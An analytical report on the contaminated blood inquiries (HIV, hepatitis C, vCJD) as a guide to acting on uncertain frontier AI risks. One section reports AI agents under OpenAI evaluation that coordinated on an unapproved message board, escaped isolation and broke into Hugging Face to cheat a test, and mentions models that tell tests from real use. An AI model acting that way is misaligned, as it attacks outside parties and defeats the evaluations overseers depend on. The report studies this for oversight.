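# Acting on uncertain AI risks: lessons from the contaminated blood inquiries

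## What happened with contaminated blood, and the AI decisions it is compared with

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, hospitals in Britain, Canada, the United States and several other countries gave patients blood and blood products that carried viruses. Tens of thousands of people caught HIV, hepatitis C or both. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024) estimates that more than 3,000 died in the UK alone. Official inquiries later asked why doctors, blood services and governments had waited for proof of a danger that many of them already suspected. In the late 1990s the same institutions faced a new possible danger, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease linked to eating beef infected with BSE ("mad cow disease"). Nobody knew whether blood could pass it on. This time the authorities acted before any transmission through blood had been found, and some of their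 limits on who could give blood lasted more than twenty years.

People who develop and regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face similar decisions. They must choose whether to train, release or withdraw a model while the evidence about its dangers is still thin. The blood cases are useful for comparison because investigators have gone through the minutes, memos and testimony, and can often say who knew what, in which month, and what happened next.

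### Haemophilia and its treatments

Haemophilia is a disorder in which the blood has too little of one of the proteins that make it clot. It is usually inherited and much more common in men. People with haemophilia A lack factor VIII, and people with haemophilia B lack factor IX. In severe cases, the level of the protein is below 1% of the average. Most bleeding is internal, into joints, muscles and sometimes the brain, and repeated bleeds destroy the joints. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry, people with untreated severe haemophilia before the 1950s could expect to live only into their twenties.

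Treatment replaces the missing factor. Whole blood or plasma could do this, but only in volumes that strained the heart. In 1965 Judith Pool, a Stanford University researcher, worked out how blood banks could make and store cryoprecipitate, the sludge that separates out when frozen plasma thaws slowly. It was a far more concentrated source of factor VIII, and a dose could come from one donor or a few. Peter Jones, a haemophilia doctor, wrote in 1972 that patients could expect a normal life-span. But cryoprecipitate needed a deep freeze, careful thawing and a slow infusion, which usually meant hours in hospital. Nobody knew how much factor a given donor's plasma contained.

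Factor concentrate removed most of these nuisances. Manufacturers pooled plasma from thousands of donors, extracted the clotting protein and freeze-dried it. Patients could keep the powder in a kitchen fridge, add sterile water and inject it at home. The dose was predictable because pooling evened out the differences between donors. Boys missed less school and men could keep jobs. UK consumption of factor VIII grew fourfold from about 1973, and between 1977 and 1983 commercial manufacturers supplied more than half of the concentrate. Doctors had good reason to like the product, and the Infected Blood Inquiry thought this almost certainly made them slower to listen to concerns about it.

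### How the infections spread

Pooling donations made concentrate convenient but also dangerous. The Krever Commission (1997), the Canadian inquiry into the blood system, set out how to calculate the risk. If a proportion *p* of donors carries an infection and *n* donors contribute to a pool, the chance that the pool contains at least one infected donation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one donor in 10,000 is infected, a pool of 10,000 donors has a 63% chance of contamination, and a pool of 20,000 has an 86% chance. For a pool of 192 donations, the UK average in 1971, the formula gives about 2%. Someone who injected concentrate several times a month ran this risk again with each new batch.

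Paid donors increased the risk of contamination because they sold plasma so often. In July 1983 Michael Rodell, a vice-president of the American manufacturer Armour, told a US advisory committee that four infected people, each selling plasma 40 to 60 times a year, could contaminate the world's entire supply of factor VIII concentrate. His analysis covered only concentrate made from American plasma, which manufacturers exported to many countries.

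Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could transmit hepatitis. After a test for hepatitis B arrived in the early 1970s, it became clear that another virus caused most of the remaining cases. Doctors called the disease non-A non-B hepatitis until 1988, when the Chiron Corporation announced that it had cloned the hepatitis C virus. Many people have no symptoms for years after infection, but 20 to 30% of patients develop cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver, within about 20 years, and around 60% within 40 to 50.

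HIV was new, and it too had a long incubation period. Without treatment, symptoms typically appear eight to ten years after infection. Infections had most probably begun in the US in 1978 and in the UK in 1979, and the first report of what became known as AIDS was published in June 1981. Because symptoms took so long to appear, the patients doctors could count in 1982 or 1983 were a small fraction of those already infected.

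vCJD combined a long incubation period with the absence of any practical test for donors. The Infected Blood Inquiry lists five confirmed or probable infections through blood in the UK. Three of the five people had symptoms, and all have died. Health authorities have also told a significant number of other recipients that they are at increased risk, and some of them have since found it harder to get dental or medical treatment.

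### The toll

About 1,250 people with bleeding disorders in the UK caught HIV from their treatment, including about 380 children. Almost all of the 1,250 also had hepatitis C, and three quarters have died. A further 2,400 to 5,000 people with bleeding disorders developed chronic hepatitis C without HIV. Transfusions infected far more people than concentrates did. They infected about 26,800 people with hepatitis C between 1970 and 1991, often after childbirth or surgery, and 80 to 100 with HIV. Treloar's, a boarding school with its own haemophilia centre, had 122 pupils with haemophilia between 1970 and 1987. The Infected Blood Inquiry understands that only around 30 of them are still alive.

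The American totals cover HIV alone. The Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995) estimates that HIV infected more than half of the country's 16,000 people with haemophilia and over 12,000 transfusion recipients.

Canadian counts of infections differ. The Canadian Encyclopedia gives at least 2,000 people infected with HIV between 1980 and 1985, and 30,000 with hepatitis C between 1980 and 1990. *Canadian inquiry assesses blame for tainted blood supply* (1997), a summary of Justice Krever's findings published a month after his report, gives more than 1,200 HIV infections and roughly 60,000 hepatitis C infections. The polling firm Ipsos (1998) cited Krever for up to 30,000 hepatitis C infections from 1986 to 1990 alone. The counts cover different years, which probably explains part of the gap. The rest may be because people can carry hepatitis C for decades without knowing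 it, so any total is an estimate.

### The inquiries

France investigated first. In 1991 the government asked Michel Lucas, head of its social affairs inspectorate, to carry out an administrative inspection, which lacked a court's powers. In September he reported that the national transfusion centre had kept distributing unheated concentrate in 1985 after its managers knew of the contamination, and criminal trials followed.

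The US Department of Health and Human Services commissioned an expert committee from the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body. This IOM committee, which could not compel witnesses, reported in 1995. It concluded that blood banks and government agencies had repeatedly chosen the mildest donor screening measures they could defend. Wary of hindsight, it also accepted that the official responses had not conflicted with the science of the day, and observed that those responses had exposed the people who made them to very little criticism.

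Ireland held two judicial tribunals with power to summon witnesses. The Finlay Tribunal reported in 1997 on anti-D, an injection given to some women after childbirth, which had infected many of them with hepatitis C. It blamed the Blood Transfusion Service Board, which had used plasma from a patient with a history of jaundice. The Lindsay Tribunal, which examined the infection of people with haemophilia, reported in 2002 and criticised the same board for being slow to withdraw unheated concentrate.

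Canada's federal government set up the Krever Commission under Justice Horace Krever in October 1993. The commission heard over 400 witnesses and fought in court for the right to name people who had failed in their duties. Its *Commission of Inquiry on the Blood System in Canada, final report* (1997) found that hundreds of people could have avoided HIV infection if regulators and suppliers had taken precautions in the early 1980s. The Government of Canada accepted Krever's conclusions on the federal role "in their entirety and without reservation" in *The Krever Report* (1997), published the same day.

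Britain took longest, and its inquiry, under the judge Sir Brian Langstaff, began only in 2018 (Wright 2024, *Blood on their hands*). The Inquiries Act 2005, which governed it, lets a chair compel evidence but not rule on civil or criminal liability. Langstaff reported on 20 May 2024 that the disaster "could largely, though not entirely, have been avoided". His conclusion is harsher than the American one, and he had far more evidence, including over 4,000 witness statements.

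### Two sequences of events

Most of the dates for HIV and hepatitis come from the milestones that the Krever Commission printed at the front of its report.

- **June 1981:** The US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) publishes the first report of a rare pneumonia in homosexual men, later recognised as a sign of AIDS.
- **July 1982:** Doctors diagnose the same pneumonia in three Americans with haemophilia who had used factor VIII concentrate.
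- **January 1983:** CDC investigations strongly suggest that blood transmits the cause of AIDS.
- **March 1983:** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses the first heat-treated factor VIII concentrate.
- **May 1983:** Scientists at the Pasteur Institute in Paris isolate the virus now known as HIV.
- **July 1983:** UK authorities decide not to suspend imports of commercial concentrate.
- **September–October 1984:** Researchers report that heating concentrate can inactivate HIV.
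- **March 1985:** The FDA licenses the first HIV antibody tests.
- **October–November 1985:** The UK, then Canada, tests all blood donations for HIV.
- **May 1988:** Chiron announces the discovery of the hepatitis C virus.
- **June 1990:** Canada begins testing donations for hepatitis C.
- **September 1991:** The UK does the same.

By the mid-1990s, some doctors were considering which infection might threaten the blood supply next. *The Krever inquiry*, a commentary written while the inquiry was under way, named CJD and its variant, vCJD, as possible threats and added: "We may well be making some of the same mistakes now." But precautions against spreading vCJD through blood were introduced before any such cases were known.

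- **March 1996:** The UK government announces that a new form of CJD, found in ten mostly young people, probably came from BSE.
- **1998:** The UK stops making blood products from British plasma and orders leucodepletion, the filtering of white blood cells out of donated blood.
- **August 1999:** The FDA advises blood centres to turn away anyone who spent six months or more in the UK between 1980 and 1996. Other countries adopt similar donor deferrals.
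- **December 2003:** The UK government reports the first probable case of vCJD from a transfusion.
- **2004:** The UK bars people who have themselves had a transfusion since 1980 from giving blood.
- **2021:** The UK again allows British plasma in one class of products, immunoglobulins.
- **2022:** The US and Australia drop their deferrals for time spent in the UK.

### The AI decisions, and the evidence dilemma

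An AI company's choices start with training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that models sometimes develop new capabilities nobody predicted. The company therefore commits the money before it knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

An AI developer can use a new model internally before anyone outside has seen it. Companies increasingly do so to automate AI research, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight of this use as limited. Legal duties mostly begin at external release, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), although newer rules in California, New York and the EU call for some reporting on internal use.

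*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several options for releasing a model, including opening access gradually, admitting only approved users and keeping the model on the company's own servers. A company can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can run a copy. It can also restrict the model it releases. In 2025 several companies launched models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They had no proof that the models would, so their decision was closer to the vCJD precautions than to the response to AIDS in 1983.

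Whether a model can be withdrawn depends on how the company released it. The company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. A manufacturer of concentrate could at least ask for unused vials back. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in June 2026 for blocking or reversing releases that fall short of safety standards. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) sets out and contests this position. Reversing a release would do little once thousands of people had copied the model's weights. No single body makes all these decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes frontier AI as having "no single centre of control", and the IOM committee found much the same of American blood safety in 1983 and 1984.

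Bengio and colleagues call the difficulty of deciding when to act on AI risks the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, and evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The evidence is robust for harms from AI-generated media and for software vulnerabilities, but for risks from future capabilities it still rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Testing before release has also become less dependable, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

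The Infected Blood Inquiry found that officials in the 1980s looked for conclusive proof of what caused AIDS when they should have asked whether there was a real risk that blood might transmit it. Blood services later acted on a theoretical risk that blood could transmit vCJD. It did turn out to transmit the disease, but only five infections were recorded, which could mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was always small.

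None of the inquiries discusses AI, but people in other fields have drawn on their findings. *What can the fertility sector learn from the infected blood scandal*, by the charity PET, describes an event that applied the UK findings to fertility treatment. No published work appears to apply the findings to AI, and the comparison here is this report's own argument.

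## Recognising a warning that calls for action

In July 1982 the CDC reported a rare pneumonia in three heterosexual American men with haemophilia. The cases were few and nobody had found a germ that could explain them, but they were alarming because they fitted a disease that CDC investigators had been following for a year.

### What American scientists knew by January 1983

The CDC came across AIDS partly by accident. It controlled the American supply of pentamidine, a drug for Pneumocystis pneumonia, and in 1981 it noticed a jump in requests from Los Angeles. The first patients were all gay men, so early theories blamed something in how they lived, such as their use of the inhaled drug amyl nitrite ("poppers"). By December doctors had also found the disease in people who injected drugs, and by March 1982 the CDC's leading hypothesis was an infection. When cases appeared in people with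 haemophilia, the CDC pointed out that the affected groups had hepatitis in common. According to the Institute of Medicine, more than 90% of each group had markers of it in their blood.

Some doctors preferred another explanation for the haemophilia cases. Concentrate contained proteins other than factor VIII, and they suspected that years of injecting these had worn out the patients' immune systems.

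On 10 December 1982 the CDC published evidence that was hard to fit to this theory or to the one about poppers. The three men with haemophilia had died. Four more people with haemophilia had AIDS and a fifth probably did, and two of the five were children under ten. The CDC also described a baby in San Francisco who had received blood from 19 donors in the first month of life and had since developed the symptoms of AIDS. One of the donors turned out to have AIDS. The baby had not used poppers or spent years injecting concentrate. In January the CDC also reported on women whose only known risk was a male partner who had AIDS or was likely to get it.

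The Institute of Medicine committee judged that by January 1983 the CDC had enough evidence to conclude that blood "almost certainly" transmitted the cause of AIDS. It based this on two findings. People who belonged to no other at-risk group were getting AIDS after receiving transfusions or concentrate, which made the blood the most likely source. The disease was also spreading in the same pattern as hepatitis B, which is transmitted through blood and sex. Neither finding identified the agent or showed how many people carried it.

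The CDC held a public meeting in Atlanta on 4 January 1983 to look for ways to prevent AIDS. Donald Francis, a CDC virologist, wanted blood banks to question donors about their sexual behaviour and to use surrogate tests. Oscar Ratnoff, a prominent haemophilia specialist, said doctors already knew enough to switch from concentrate to cryoprecipitate. Francis also tried to settle how many transfusion cases the FDA's advisers would need to see before they agreed to screen donors. The meeting ended without agreement on any specific action.

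Many of those present did not accept that blood transmitted AIDS. Their main argument was that very few people with haemophilia had the disease, although thousands had used concentrate. That argument is reasonable only if symptoms appear soon after exposure, but AIDS takes years to develop, and the CDC already suspected a long incubation period.

The sceptics also remembered a recent false alarm. In 1976 the CDC had urged the government to vaccinate every American against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and some people died of complications that doctors attributed to the vaccine. The Institute of Medicine committee thought this had weakened the CDC's confidence and made other health agencies more doubtful of its warnings. Neither the CDC's director nor the office of the Assistant Secretary for Health publicly backed the CDC's scientists after the Atlanta meeting.

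### The British decision of July 1983

British doctors and officials learned most of this almost as soon as the Americans did. Harold Gunson, the government's adviser on blood transfusion, warned the Department of Health and Social Security (DHSS) in July 1982. At a meeting at Heathrow in January 1983, the virologist John Craske told 21 haemophilia doctors that AIDS was untreatable and that 45% of the American patients had died. In March Bruce Evatt of the CDC wrote to Arthur Bloom, who chaired the organisation of UK haemophilia centre directors, that the epidemic was evolving "with a frightening pace". Thirteen Americans with haemophilia had confirmed AIDS, and preliminary data suggested that about half of all Americans with haemophilia had abnormal immune cells. The Infected Blood Inquiry found no evidence that Bloom circulated the letter.

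Spence Galbraith directed the Communicable Disease Surveillance Centre, which tracked infections in England and Wales. On 9 May 1983, after reviewing the literature, he sent the DHSS a paper called *Action on AIDS*. It recommended withdrawing all products made from blood donated in the US after 1978 "until the risk of AIDS transmission by these products has been clarified". Officials could have reversed this suspension if the worry had proved groundless.

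Four days later the leading haemophilia directors held a special meeting. They thought it prudent to keep young children and people with mild haemophilia on British products, but saw "insufficient evidence" to restrict imports for anyone else. Diana Walford, a DHSS medical officer who attended, wrote the same day that Galbraith's advice was "premature in relation to the evidence and unbalanced". She also complained that Galbraith had ignored the danger to patients of losing a major source of treatment. This was a fair point, but how much weight it deserved depended on how quickly Britain could make a substitute, and the DHSS did not find out. Infected Blood Inquiry investigators established that nobody showed Galbraith's paper to ministers or to the Chief Medical Officer.

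The biological subcommittee of the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the government on licensing, formally considered suspending imports. On 28 March its chair, Joseph Smith, had suggested a meeting on AIDS, which took place on 13 July. The members had a paper by Keith Fowler, a DHSS doctor, who doubted that a single virus caused AIDS and suspected that concentrate itself might be harming people with haemophilia. They also had an agenda on which Smith had already written possible conclusions. Beside the question of withdrawal he had put "Impracticable on grounds of supply", though he added that the conclusions would no doubt change radically.

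The subcommittee accepted that an infection probably caused AIDS, but considered the risk from concentrate small and the benefits of treatment life-saving. It decided that there would not be enough cryoprecipitate to replace concentrate, and that the risk was too small to seriously consider withdrawing American products. It advised switching to plasma collected under new American donor rules once that became feasible, but did nothing to stop imports.

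The documents did not include Galbraith's paper, Evatt's letter or a recommendation made three weeks earlier by the Council of Europe, which had urged governments to avoid concentrate from large pools wherever possible. Galbraith attended the meeting, but accounts of what he said there conflict. Smith did not remember him mentioning the paper. Christopher Bartlett, a colleague who later testified on Galbraith's behalf, understood that he had repeated his advice aloud, and said the outcome left him "completely bowled over". Galbraith was seriously ill with arthritis that summer, which may explain why he made so little impression. Two earlier British inquiries had assumed that the subcommittee weighed his paper and rejected it.

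The full Committee on Safety of Medicines endorsed the decision a week later with little or no discussion. Lord Glenarthur, the minister responsible for blood, was "completely unaware" of the meeting. The subcommittee had said that its view of the risk might change and that it should look at the matter again. The Infected Blood Inquiry searched for such a review and found none.

### Counting cases and judging risk

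Langstaff's main criticism of the meeting was that the subcommittee "conflated incidence with risk". Incidence is the number of cases that have appeared, while risk combines the chance of harm with how bad it would be. The number of past cases is a decent guide to the risk of an injury that happens at once, but it can be badly misleading for a disease with a long incubation period.

American AIDS cases were doubling about every six months, and doctors thought that symptoms could take two years or more to appear. If infections were growing at the same rate, they would double four times in two years, so for every person who was visibly ill there might be about 16 already infected. Anyone in the meeting could have made this estimate, although it would have been far too low because the true incubation period was several times longer.

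Bloom, the most influential haemophilia doctor at the 13 July meeting, had argued in May that the number of cases was small and that he knew of no proven case among British patients. The Infected Blood Inquiry inferred that he said much the same at the meeting. Langstaff called this a "scientifically inept" way to judge the danger. The danger depended on how likely a batch of concentrate was to contain an infected donation and how many batches each patient used. AIDS was also untreatable and usually fatal, so even a small chance of catching it was a serious risk.

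The subcommittee also seems to have reasoned as if the only alternative to imported concentrate was no treatment. It described concentrate as life-saving, which was sometimes true, but British concentrate and cryoprecipitate saved lives too. The haemophilia directors were already telling doctors to prefer cryoprecipitate for young children and newly diagnosed patients, which makes sense only if they thought cryoprecipitate was safer.

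The subcommittee also took comfort from the government's plan for Britain to make all its own concentrate. Smith believed this was a few months away, but the new factory could not raise output until 1986 at the earliest, three years too late to prevent the infections happening that summer.

The official reason for the decision was supply, which is the hardest part to judge now. Richard Lane, who ran the main British laboratory making concentrate, had reported in April that it could not produce freeze-dried cryoprecipitate in quantity. But the regional transfusion centres made an ordinary frozen version, and several of their directors told the Infected Blood Inquiry that they could have expanded production within days or weeks. One said that nobody had asked. Lane objected to expanding it for a different reason, which was that it would take plasma away from his laboratory. The directors were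 remembering events from nearly 40 years before, and one of them, Jean Harrison, thought there would not have been enough cryoprecipitate for everyone. Some patients might have had to give up preventive injections and treat bleeds as they occurred. Gunson, who knew the transfusion service well, attended the meeting and might have been expected to raise the possibility of expanding production. Even so, the members based their decision on a shortage whose size they had not investigated.

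The subcommittee may also have heard one opinion twice. The Haemophilia Society, the patients' charity, was lobbying against a ban on imports, and Langstaff thought the subcommittee probably knew this. But the society had taken its view from its medical advisers, whose panel Bloom chaired. The subcommittee's members could easily have thought that doctors and patients had reached the same conclusion separately.

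### Two questions about the evidence

Officials and doctors kept asking whether anyone had proved that blood products transmitted AIDS, and ministers and officials repeatedly said in public that there was "no conclusive proof". In October 1983, after a British patient with haemophilia had died of AIDS, Bloom told colleagues that patients did not need to stop using commercial concentrate because there was no proof that it was the cause. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry, if officials and doctors had asked whether there was a real risk, the answer would have been yes by the end of 1982 at the latest.

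According to Langstaff, showing that an agent causes a disease takes more evidence than showing that there is enough risk to justify a precaution, and showing that someone ought to consider precautions takes less still. By this standard, the case of the San Francisco baby gave health authorities ample reason to work out what they would do if transfusions spread AIDS, even though it did not prove that they did.

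Krever made the same point in his Canadian report, arguing that action to reduce a risk should not wait for scientific certainty. Others applied a similar principle at the time. In May 1983 a Council of Europe expert committee acknowledged that it had no absolute proof of a transmissible agent, but recommended acting as if there were one. Willem van Aken, medical director of the Dutch transfusion service's central laboratory, later said that his colleagues had struggled with limited evidence in late 1982, but thought it would be "absolutely utterly irresponsible" to do nothing about a serious risk. Dutch doctors moved many patients to cryoprecipitate or local concentrate. About 15% of Dutch people with severe haemophilia caught HIV, a much lower proportion than in the UK. Some of that difference may be due to how much American concentrate each country was already using, rather than to precautions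 taken in 1983.

In 1983, people did not need to know what caused AIDS before acting to protect people with haemophilia. Concentrate from thousands of donors was the most likely way for a virus to reach them, and it was also to blame if the cause was excess protein. Fowler's theory therefore gave the subcommittee a reason to restrict the product, though in practice it made the danger seem less certain. The cause mattered more for choosing a remedy, since heating concentrate might kill a virus but would do nothing about foreign protein.

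The principle has limits. Langstaff suggested reversing the usual question and asking whether there was any evidence that a product was free of the risk. In December 1983 the *British Medical Journal* published an article conceding that there was no such evidence for any factor product. But no manufacturer can prove that a product is free of every possible danger, and a regulator who demanded that proof without prior reason for suspicion would have to ban nearly everything. Langstaff meant the question for cases where investigators have already found a real risk. Krever's principle likewise removes an excuse for waiting, but gives little guidance on which precaution to take or how burdensome it may be. Galbraith had three strong grounds for suspicion in May 1983: patients with no other explanation for their illness, a known route of transmission, and a death rate that was already clear.

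### Were they following the science of the day?

People who defend the July 1983 decision say that it reflected what scientists knew, and they are partly right. Most scientists did not accept the virus as the cause of AIDS until Robert Gallo announced his findings in April 1984. The French team that first isolated it had published in May 1983, but its work drew little attention. Michael Rawlins, who sat on the full Committee on Safety of Medicines, told the Infected Blood Inquiry he hoped its members would have acted differently had they known that a virus caused AIDS and how often American donors carried it.

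Langstaff took this as support for his own view, because Galbraith's paper addressed both points and Rawlins thought the subcommittee should have seen it. That seems a little generous to the paper, which could not have shown how many donors were infected. But Smith, who chaired the meeting, testified that he had been almost certain since the end of 1982 of the more important point, that a new virus was responsible.

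The defence that critics are judging with hindsight is even weaker for what happened after the meeting. Six days later, Michael Rodell of Armour gave the FDA's advisers his warning about four infected donors. A patient died in August. In January 1984 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a study of 18 suspected transfusion cases, with the conclusion that blood components could transmit AIDS and that donors without symptoms could be infectious. Even if the members' view was reasonable on 13 July, they had said it might need revising, and nobody went back to it.

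The IOM committee was milder about the American response, which it found compatible with the available science, although too cautious. On the recall of concentrate in July 1983, it concluded that the evidence might have justified taking all of it off the market until more was known, but that "the facts clearly did not compel such an aggressive approach". The apparent contradiction with Langstaff arises partly because American regulators were considering the whole supply of concentrate, while the British subcommittee could separate imports from British products.

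The rest comes from the test each inquiry applied. The IOM committee asked whether the evidence forced officials to act. Langstaff asked what they should have done if patients' safety came first. Incomplete evidence seldom forces a decision and can be compatible with opposite ones. Galbraith's proposal fitted the science of May 1983 as well as the subcommittee's refusal did. Consistency with the evidence is therefore a poor defence of a decision, and the IOM committee's own criticism of timid officials supports this. Langstaff's test is better for a safety regulator, provided that the regulator also counts the harm a precaution might do.

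### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same questions apply to a recent warning about AI. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was evaluating the agents on cybersecurity tasks and was supposed to be keeping them separate from one another. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI said the agents were trying to get the solutions to the test.

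Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then investigated, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not approved and worked together for days on ways to cheat the evaluation. According to METR's full report, about 700 joined the attack. Its investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly interested in learning how the evaluation was scored, and less in stealing the answers.

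OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", as the *Los Angeles Times* (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The danger it warned of is less obvious than the phrase suggests.

The incident proves that agents meant to be isolated can find one another, cooperate in large numbers and attack the computers of an organisation that has nothing to do with their task. Doctors in 1982 had to infer from a handful of patients that blood might carry AIDS, whereas we already know that the agents got out. The incident is also strong evidence that OpenAI's containment was inadequate, whatever else is true of its models.

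The break-in is much weaker evidence about how AI models behave in ordinary use. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking, so they had the skills and some encouragement to look for weaknesses. None of the findings shows that they wanted to hurt anyone or to escape human control for good. They seem to have wanted only a better test score, though agents that will attack a stranger's computers for that might do so for other goals too. The 1,200 agents were also reading one another's messages, much as the Haemophilia Society was repeating Bloom's advice, so the break-in is closer to one event than to 1,200 when estimating how often such things happen.

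Three investigators spent six days in all at OpenAI's premises, and the company could redact what they published, although METR stated that it had mentioned any redaction that removed something important to its conclusions. An outside team with more time might reach a different view of why the agents did it.

The incident doesn't prove that AI agents will cause a catastrophe, but a regulator who looked only for such proof would be making Bloom's mistake. It is more useful to ask whether there is a real risk that agents like these will break into systems outside their tests again, possibly with worse results, and there plainly is. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had disclosed similar cases of agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

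How much regulatory action that answer justifies is open to argument. It strongly supports better isolation of agents under test, which would help whether they were after the answers or the scoring rules. It gives some support for holding back the models involved until someone understands what they did. A general halt to training would need further evidence, chiefly that the behaviour persists outside tests and that developers cannot contain it. The case for retraining the models depends on why they acted as they did, just as the case for heat treatment depended on AIDS being caused by a virus.

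METR wants companies to log every incident of this kind and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the investigations. Because doctors reported AIDS cases to one place, the CDC could tell in 1982 that cases were doubling every six months. Nobody has a comparable count of incidents involving AI agents, so a rise in published incidents could mean that agents are misbehaving more often, or that companies are running more agents or have become more willing to report.

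## Estimating a risk before the harm has been counted

Doctors could tell from the CDC's count of AIDS cases how fast the disease was growing, but not how many people were already infected, which was the number that mattered to anyone about to receive blood. To estimate that number, someone had to guess how long people carried the virus before they fell ill.

### From cases to infections

On 1 May 1983 the *Observer*, a British newspaper, called AIDS "a medical time-bomb for Britain". Doctors had reported only 15 British cases, but the paper warned that many more people could be carrying the disease because the incubation period was up to three years. The Infected Blood Inquiry cites the warning as a concise statement of the right way to think about the danger.

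A reader could have turned the warning into a number with simple arithmetic. Suppose that infections double every *d* months and that people fall ill exactly *L* months after infection. Everyone who is ill today caught the virus at least *L* months ago, and infections have doubled *L*/*d* times since then, so there are now 2^(*L*/*d*) infections for every case.

With a three-year delay and a doubling time of six months, the multiplier is 2⁶, or 64, so 15 cases imply 960 infections. With a doubling time of twelve months, it is 2³, or 8, so 15 cases imply 120. Both doubling times are assumptions. American cases were doubling about every six months, but nobody knew whether British infections were doubling as fast. Even under the slower assumption, there would have been eight times as many infections as cases, far more than Bloom's reassurance about the small number of cases suggested.

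The delay between infection and symptoms was harder to estimate than the doubling time. At the Atlanta meeting in January 1983, the CDC presented data in which symptoms appeared 4 to 17 months after infection. In March, the US Public Health Service put the delay at two months to two years. A British official who used a 17-month delay and a six-month doubling time would have estimated only about 107 infections from the 15 cases.

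These early figures were bound to be too short, because when a disease is new, only those who fall ill quickly have had time to do so. Someone who caught HIV in 1980 and developed AIDS in 1990 could not have been counted as an AIDS case in 1983. A few researchers suspected a much longer delay. Edgar Engleman of Stanford proposed in 1982 that AIDS was caused by a retrovirus, a type of virus that can stay in the body for years before causing disease. But most decision-makers assumed a delay of about a year, or two to three at most.

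The formula is crude because it doesn't account for how incubation periods vary from person to person, and it overstates infections once an epidemic's growth slows. It also works only for a disease that is still spreading, a limit that became important with vCJD.

### What pooling does to a small risk

If *p* is a rough estimate of the share of donors who are infected, the risk from one donation is *p*, and the risk from concentrate made from a pool of *n* donations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one donor in 10,000 is infected, a single donation carries a 0.01% risk, while concentrate made from 20,000 donations carries an 86% risk.

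The Infected Blood Inquiry worked out the size of real pools from product labels, batch records and letters. The last column below shows the formula's result for each pool, assuming that one donor in 10,000 was infected so that only pool size varies. In reality, infection was more common among paid American donors than among British volunteers.

| Source of the factor VIII | Donations in a pool | Chance that the pool is contaminated |
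|---|---|---|
| Single donation | 1 | 0.01% |
| Oxford, 1971 | 192 | 2% |
| Scotland, 1978–84 | 800–2,200 | 8–20% |
| Main English laboratory, 1982–85 | about 6,000 | 45% |
| American manufacturers, mid-1970s | 10,000–30,000 | 63–95% |

British plasma pools grew partly because of a reassuring study of much smaller ones. Rosemary Biggs, a leading haemophilia specialist in Oxford, looked at patients treated between 1969 and 1971 and found that concentrate caused no "dangerous increase" in jaundice compared with cryoprecipitate. The concentrate she studied came from pools averaging about 190 donations. In March 1973 a government expert group repeated her conclusion, and by June the main English laboratory was planning pools of about 1,250. Biggs had estimated that one donor in 800 carried hepatitis B. At that rate, and before any screening, a pool of 192 had a 21% chance of contamination and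 a pool of 1,250 had a 79% chance. Her finding may have been right for the pools she studied, but it could not be relied on for pools of 1,250.

Biggs had some reason to doubt that the formula matched experience, because it gives the chance that a pool is contaminated, not the chance that a patient becomes ill. A 1949 study found jaundice in 0.8% of people given whole blood, 1.3% of those given plasma from ten donors or fewer, and 11.9% of those given plasma from at least 300. If each donation had carried a 0.8% risk, the formula would have predicted that 91% of the largest pools were contaminated. Much of the gap is probably due to infected people who never developed jaundice, just as people could have HIV without having AIDS. In 1985 Peter Kernoff, Christine Lee and colleagues reported that the risk of non-A non-B hepatitis was close to 100% after a patient's first exposure to concentrate.

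### One case per million

On 22 June 1983 the American Red Cross, the American Association of Blood Banks and a council representing community blood centres issued a joint statement in which they estimated the risk of AIDS from transfusion at "one case per million patients transfused". Patients had begun asking for blood from relatives and friends, and the organisations wanted to discourage this because they thought it would disrupt the donor system without making blood safer. According to the Institute of Medicine, many officials in the blood banks, the plasma industry and the FDA accepted the low estimate with little question. The blood banks kept it throughout 1983 as the evidence against it grew.

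The estimate of one per million covered only AIDS cases, so it left out everyone who was infected but still well. Later counts show that this omission was large. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, grouped suspected transfusion cases by the year in which the patient received the blood. There were 56 for 1978, and the number rose every year to 714 for 1984. At a risk of one per million, 56 million people would have needed transfusions in 1978, a quarter of the American population. In 1984 it would have been 714 million, three times the population. Some of the suspected cases may have had another cause, but the count also left out the many infected people who had not yet developed AIDS when it ended in June 1992.

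Another way to reconstruct the risk is to test old blood. Researchers stored about 200,000 samples from people who gave blood in late 1984 and early 1985 in the four American metropolitan areas with the most AIDS. *Prevalence of antibodies to human immunodeficiency virus type 1 among blood donors* (1989) reported that one in 625 donations had antibodies to HIV. According to the CDC, when blood banks in one region traced people who had received blood from infected donors, 70% had HIV antibodies. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about one in 900 for each unit of blood in the worst-affected cities. This estimate combines data from different places and is a poor guide to the risk in the rest of the country, but it is roughly a thousand times the official figure.

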